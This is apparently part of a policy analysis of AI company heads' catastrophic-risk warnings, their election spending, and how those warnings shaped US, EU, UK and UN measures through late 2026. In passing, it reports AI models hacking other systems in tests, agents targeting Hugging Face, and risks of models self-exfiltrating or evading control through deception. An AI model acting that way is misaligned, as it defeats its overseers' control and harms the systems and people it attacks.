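*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by figures from OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as trying to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who propose them. This complicates the capture accusation, because company heads who wanted strict rules as a barrier to rivals would not pay to defeat a legislator who proposed them. Brockman's money fits better with the prediction that companies want to delay regulation, since existing state laws would have been replaced by a national rulebook that did not yet exist.

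Brockman gave as an individual, while his chief executive, Altman, was calling for limits on superintelligence by the end of 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. He called the matter "so much of a distraction". He may have come to agree with Altman's warnings, or he may have seen that the money was achieving little and attracting bad publicity.

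Anthropic's donations fit its warnings, with some qualifications. Anthropic forbade one recipient, Public First, to spend its donations on any candidate's election, although Birnbaum's headline, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, suggests that the company was paying for campaigns. The condition has limited effect, because a group that receives money for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Anthropic's leaders also give for ordinary political reasons. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Brown gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC while Anthropic was trying to improve its relations with the Trump administration.

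All AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by 3 November, according to White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*. Of this, $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. Several other totals are in circulation, and they measure different things:

- **$250 million** is White's figure for AI and cryptocurrency super PACs combined. More than two thirds of it came from cryptocurrency.
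- **More than $180 million** is Campaign Legal Center's figure for what AI developers, executives and investors gave to super PACs and to groups that need not name their donors. It includes money that nobody had spent on a candidate.
- **$446 million** is Musk's own spending on the elections, according to Steinhorn (2026), in *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing*. Much of it had no particular connection with AI.

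These totals exclude Meta's committees for state elections. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on the committees.

Leading the Future avoided most close races in the autumn. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The largest amount in such a race supported the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate contest. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI money behind her at nearly $4.1 million, and Stan puts it at $4.8 million. In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who lost his seat. But Democrats did well across the country on election night, so neither result is good evidence of what voters thought about AI.

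One advertisement in Kansas did discuss AI. In it, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future promoted the technology and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican the group supported lost.

### The Associated Press analysis

On 27 September 2026, two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, the Associated Press examined what the companies stood to gain. Its analysis, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), suggested that they had political goals before the November elections and could make money by selling shares to the public. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the agency that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to want public favour and the power to set the terms of their own safety checks.

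The analysis distinguishes the companies' aims from Coxon's, since the companies treated his post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a version of the delay accusation, saying that talk of existential risk drew attention away from existing dangers such as the military use of AI, in which "these systems are already used to kill people".

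Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Its representatives also said that independent auditors should check the companies' progress if the government would not regulate them.

The claim about setting the terms fits the voluntary measures well, because a company that invites outside evaluators can decide whom to admit and what they may see. It fits Anthropic's legislative proposals less well, because a government with the power to block models could overrule the company. Whoever writes the first draft of a law still has some influence over the final text. The suggestion about share sales is weaker for OpenAI, since Altman has said the company will not sell shares to the public in 2026.

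### People who play the danger down

Those who dismiss the warnings have money at stake too. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, would probably sell fewer chips if developers slowed down, and the export controls that Anthropic supports would also reduce Nvidia's sales in China. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in OpenAI and in many smaller AI companies. In 2024 Meta gave away models for others to run, and SB 1047 could have made Meta liable for some of what those users did. David Sacks, who blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for calls to slow down, is a technology investor and an adviser to President Trump. The president has a political interest, because AI has been a major source of recent economic growth.

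Each accusation against those who warn of extinction can also be made, in some form, against those who offer reassurance. Reassurance can be advertising, since investors in a chipmaker want to hear that demand will keep growing. Strict rules can favour companies that already meet them, so companies that would struggle to meet them can gain from light ones. The accusation of delay applies at least as well to Leading the Future as to anyone who warns of extinction. Anthropic wrote in February that no federal framework was on the horizon. Without one, overriding state laws would have left companies with fewer obligations on their present products.

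None of this proves the optimists are insincere. Andreessen and Horowitz have argued against strict rules for years and paid $50 million to oppose them, and sincere belief and self-interest could both explain this. Huang has been less consistent, going from advising restraint to urging speed within weeks. The change suited Nvidia, but he may also have been reacting to Amodei's essay, which he thought was wrong.

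### Which explanations can hold together

The early writings and private emails rule out the simplest form of the advertising accusation, that the fear was made up to sell products. They are consistent with Serazio's version, in which a sincere warning also impresses investors. No record rules out that effect, and nobody has measured it.

Regulatory capture cannot explain the whole industry's behaviour, because its members funded opposing sides in the same elections. It could still explain Anthropic's, because the rules Anthropic prefers would both reduce the danger it describes and hold back its Chinese competitors. To tell concern for safety from commercial interest, observers would need to see Anthropic support a rule that made people safer but took away the company's lead. Amodei's September plan is not such a rule, since he wrote that American companies should not give up more than their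 lead over China.

The claim that companies issued the warnings as a deliberate plan to delay regulation has the least support. No released message describes such a plan, and Anthropic supported several of the laws it would have aimed to prevent. The warnings may still have unintentionally delayed rules on current products.

OpenAI's lobbying and Brockman's donations show that the company has not consistently supported binding rules to match its warnings, but they do not show that Altman is faking his fear. He and his colleagues could believe that AI may end humanity, that OpenAI is the safest company to build it, and therefore that a law that slows OpenAI down makes the world more dangerous. People with those beliefs would issue sincere warnings while opposing many of the rules that the warnings seem to call for, and they would also make a great deal of money.

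## How the warnings entered hearings, summits and laws

Whatever company heads hoped to gain from their warnings, officials have repeated them in speeches and diplomatic texts, and legislators have written parts of them into law. But officials also heard the argument from academics and campaigners, and had other reasons to regulate AI. The record shows fairly well what developers asked for and what governments adopted, but much less clearly who persuaded whom.

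### How to trace influence

Borrowed wording is often the best clue to who influenced a government document. If an unusual phrase appears in a company's testimony and later in the document, it probably came from the testimony, unless both writers took it from somewhere else. Dates can rule out influence, since a speech cannot affect a document written before it, but they cannot prove it. Attendance lists show who had a chance to persuade.

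Participants' own accounts are useful but can be unreliable. In 2023 Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that President Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Biden had already met the heads of several AI companies by then, so the anecdote may exaggerate the film's influence.

This evidence has to be weighed against what governments would have done anyway. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so some regulation was coming whether or not any company head mentioned extinction.

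The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), distinguished the agenda (the subjects officials take seriously at a given time) from the alternatives (the remedies they consider). A speaker can have a lot of influence over one and very little over the other.

### 2023: from a hearing to a summit

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He proposed safety tests, independent audits and an agency to license the most capable models. One test would check whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he was qualified to administer such rules, Altman said he loved his current job.

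In September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, outlined a proposal for an independent body to license advanced models, but Congress never passed a law to create it.

The phrase about self-replication reappeared on 21 July, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models before release, with help from outsiders, for dangers including the ability to "self-replicate". The word appears again, still in quotation marks, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act. Altman, who had raised the idea in the Senate, was probably not its original source. OpenAI had described a test for self-replication in March, which had been devised and run by researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation founded by Paul Christiano.

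The July commitments carried no penalties. In October Biden went further with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The order covered models that might evade human control through deception, among others.

Ursula von der Leyen quoted the CAIS statement to the European Parliament on 13 September. No other head of a major public institution had given it such prominence. The speech is poor evidence that the statement changed the AI Act, because a parliamentary committee had approved rules for general-purpose models on 11 May, five days before Altman's testimony and 19 days before the statement. Von der Leyen also proposed an international panel of scientists like the one on climate change, and the UN General Assembly created such a panel in 2025.

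British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a summit on AI safety on 7 June, eight days after the CAIS statement. He had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". But Sunak had already set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April, so the warnings may have changed the scale and subject of an existing plan.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the EU. They accepted that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but did not mention extinction. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act five weeks later, and its preamble repeats the phrase about control word for word. A preamble guides the interpretation of a law but creates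 no duties.

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Developers agreed to let governments test their models, but neither institute could block a release.

### The reversal of 2024 and 2025

In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. California's legislators sought enforceable rules in SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to keep the ability to shut a model down. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) co-sponsored it, giving it the most direct connection to the CAIS statement of any bill described here.

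Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size. He argued that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people a "false sense of security".

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three weeks later France held the next summit in Paris and called it the AI Action Summit, without the word "safety". Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also used developers' requests for regulation as an argument against it, warning that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. About 60 countries signed the summit's statement,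 but the United States and Britain did not.

Britain's safety institute became the AI Security Institute within days of the summit, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In July, the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025) opened with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", but it also included government tests of whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Worries about misuse fitted a policy of national security and competition more easily than worries about loss of control did.

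Company heads had not withdrawn their warnings, though Altman no longer wanted government approval before release. The election had changed who was listening.

State legislators kept pursuing AI safety laws. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the bill, used their report to draft a milder one. Newsom signed the new bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the law closer to California's.

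| Measure | What it took from the catastrophic-risk argument | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as examples of "systemic risk" | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties from weapons, cyberattacks or AI acting with little human oversight | Would have required reasonable care, a means of shutdown and outside audits |
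| SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident; includes models that evade their developer's control | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents; assess risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act, 2025, as amended | Much the same dangers as SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |

Courts cannot measure a probability of extinction, so legislators wrote the warning into enforceable law as a number of casualties, which courts can count. Fifty casualties is far short of human extinction, but the laws kept the mechanisms that people like Amodei and Bengio describe, including AI that escapes control. The rule on internal use comes closest to the warnings of 2026, because a model can escape its developer's control before anyone sells it.

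SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, rely mainly on disclosure. A company that publishes a poor safety framework and follows it may not break any rule.

### The Security Council, September 2026

Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, eleven days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Bengio spoke first. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face OpenAI's agents had targeted in July, also took part.

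The UN Security Council had discussed AI before 2026. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists formal meetings in July 2023 and December 2024. At the 2023 meeting, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The United Nations' record of a September 2025 debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, shows speakers describing the misuse of AI as a possible existential threat. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that the 2026 meeting was the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

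ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Altman as telling the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei called for common standards for testing, ways to verify what models can do, and an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons. Altman wanted international standards, fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Both men said their companies, which had released new models in the previous week, would slow down if they saw a threat.

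Bengio called for governments to license advanced AI and cited the companies' own statements in support. He told ambassadors that the companies "admit their products pose catastrophic risks" but have offered no convincing solution. He also rejected the excuse that competition leaves them no choice. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that the companies have "told us they would slow down if they could" and that they can.

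Governments disagreed over binding AI safety measures. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had urged such measures before the Council meeting, but neither the United States nor China supported them. In his General Assembly speech on 22 September, Trump used the phrase "globalist scheme" and mocked people who "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all". At the Council, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any new global structure to constrain AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued for open-source models and each country's freedom to choose its own technology.

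The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, spoke more clearly about the company heads' influence than anyone else in the room. He said that they were telling governments that "it cannot be left to them" to prevent disaster, and that "they are right". In the same speech he promised that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. His officials had presumably prepared that promise before Altman spoke, so it can't have been a reaction to his testimony, but it could well have been a reaction to the essays and incidents of the preceding weeks.

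### The White House Accord

Six days after the Council met, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Google's Sundar Pichai signed for their companies, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

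1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

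The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text allows that laws might eventually follow, and participants disagreed about how much remained to be done. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg also calls it a start in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), but he describes its purpose as giving customers confidence that the technology works as intended, a much narrower aim than preventing extinction.

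Trump had called the existential threat a "hoax" earlier that month, so he is unlikely to have signed because Altman and Amodei convinced him it was real. The clause on hacking describes what OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models had done during tests that summer, which suggests that he was responding to those incidents. The UN testimony is also very unlikely to have led to the government's task force, because Trump had announced plans for an "AI Force" before the Council met. The company heads may still have had an indirect influence by making the incidents harder for him to ignore.

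The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on policy. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study of three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability". The administration therefore has loss of control on its agenda, although the president dismisses the most extreme form of that risk.

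On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. By the end of the month, each company is to set up its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Jerusalem Post) quotes a weaker promise about oversight, that companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline.

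Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial accounts, but the law sets standards for those audits and can punish auditors who ignore them. AI safety audits have no equivalent law, so a company could meet every date in the Accord by hiring a lenient auditor.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will seek support for it during its G20 presidency.

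Incident disclosure and independent checks resemble what Altman and Amodei had requested, but campaigners and academics had wanted both for years, so the resemblance is weak evidence of the two men's influence. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. The United States and China, which lead AI development, both belong to the G20. Unless one of them changes its position, the Compact will either exclude them both or require very little of them.

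### What developers asked for and what governments adopted

| Date | Request by company heads | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman: a licensing agency, safety tests and independent audits | Voluntary testing in July; compulsory reporting of test results in October, revoked in January 2025 |
| September 2026 | Amodei: outside evaluators with employee-like access, limits on the pace of progress and international standards | Voluntary controls and an external auditor or evaluator; no limit on pace and no international agreement |
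| September 2026 | Altman: international standards and fast, secure sharing of incidents | Regular meetings among the six companies to agree on standards |
| November 2026 | Amodei: compulsory audits and a legal speed limit. Altman: limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people | By early December, dates for the voluntary Accord and a British proposal |

Each time, American governments adopted less than the company heads requested. This counts against the view that officials simply do what developers tell them. It counts less against critics who look at what the same companies do in private, since several opposed particular bills while their leaders called for regulation in general.

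Of the measures proposed in speeches, policymakers adopted testing and audits, which burdened developers least. They did not adopt licences or limits on the speed of development, which could stop a product.

### Who was heard

The figures below cover the witnesses listed for the main hearings and Council meetings, except UN officials and government representatives.

| Meeting | AI companies | Academics | Civil society |
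|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, May 2023 | 2 (OpenAI, IBM) | 1 | 0 |
| Senate, July 2023 | 1 (Anthropic) | 2 | 0 |
| Security Council, July 2023 | 1 (Anthropic) | 1 | 0 |
| Security Council, December 2024 | 1 (Meta) | 1 | 0 |
| Security Council, September 2025 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Security Council, September 2026 | 3 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face) | 1 | 0 |

Eight of the 16 witnesses came from companies and eight were academics, with none from campaign groups, trade unions or consumer organisations. These categories are rough, since Meta's witness, Yann LeCun, was also a professor, and in 2025 Bengio also ran LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe AI. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists both of Bengio's roles. The six prominent meetings are also a poor guide to policy-making as a whole, because legislators held many other hearings on AI,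 including some about discrimination and workers' rights.

Private meetings were more lopsided. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including British trade unions, complained that it had shut out the people most affected by AI. Only companies signed the Accord with Trump. The leaders of his task force are all officials, though one, Scott Kupor, used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

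Being invited to speak does not guarantee influence. Bengio was outnumbered three to one at the Security Council and asked for the strictest rules of anyone who briefed it. No government adopted them, but none adopted the company heads' proposals in full either. The absence of civil society probably had more effect on which subjects were discussed. A union representative, for example, could have said a great deal about AI at work, though little about self-replicating models.

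### Do the warnings open the agenda or narrow it?

Supporters of the company heads argue that their warnings make officials take the danger seriously. A minister can dismiss a campaigner as an alarmist more easily than he can dismiss a man who says his own product may be dangerous. Miliband's speech fits this argument, and so does Sunak's decision to hold a summit, which he made within two weeks of meeting three company heads.

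Warnings from company heads seem to help when a government is already inclined to act or when a recent incident has given it a reason to, but on their own they have not kept existential risk on the agenda. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the CAIS statement on extinction risk, and none of them had renounced it when the Paris summit shifted its focus to competition. California and New York passed laws because individual legislators and campaign groups persisted, with only mixed support from developers.

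Critics reply that developers raise the issue so that they can control the policy agenda. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry gains undue influence. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, more than any other method, and advocacy in 13. The study collected informed opinions about how influence works and did not set out to measure how often it succeeds. In Kingdon's terms, critics suspect that company heads put catastrophe on the agenda and then supply alternatives that they can carry out themselves.

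In both 2023 and 2026, company heads described an enormous danger, and the White House responded with agreements that let companies inspect themselves with some outside help. Basu calls the Accord a formalisation of "industry self-regulation". But the companies aren't solely to blame for the 2026 result, because Trump had rejected stricter oversight before they signed anything, and at least one signatory wanted binding law. Trump would probably have preferred a voluntary agreement whatever Amodei asked for.

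Voluntary promises have sometimes preceded laws rather than replaced them. Companies promised to test their models in 2023 and to publish safety frameworks in 2024. California made publication compulsory in 2025. Legislators found it easier to require something that the largest developers already did, but the resulting law added little to existing practice. EU legislators, who had started before the warnings and faced lobbying for lighter rules, went further and required developers to assess and reduce the risks as well as describe them.

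The voluntary Accord will have helped bring about regulation if Congress turns its external audits into law, with standards for auditors and penalties for failing. If legislators instead cite the Accord as a reason to leave the companies alone, the critics will have a much better case than they had in 2023.
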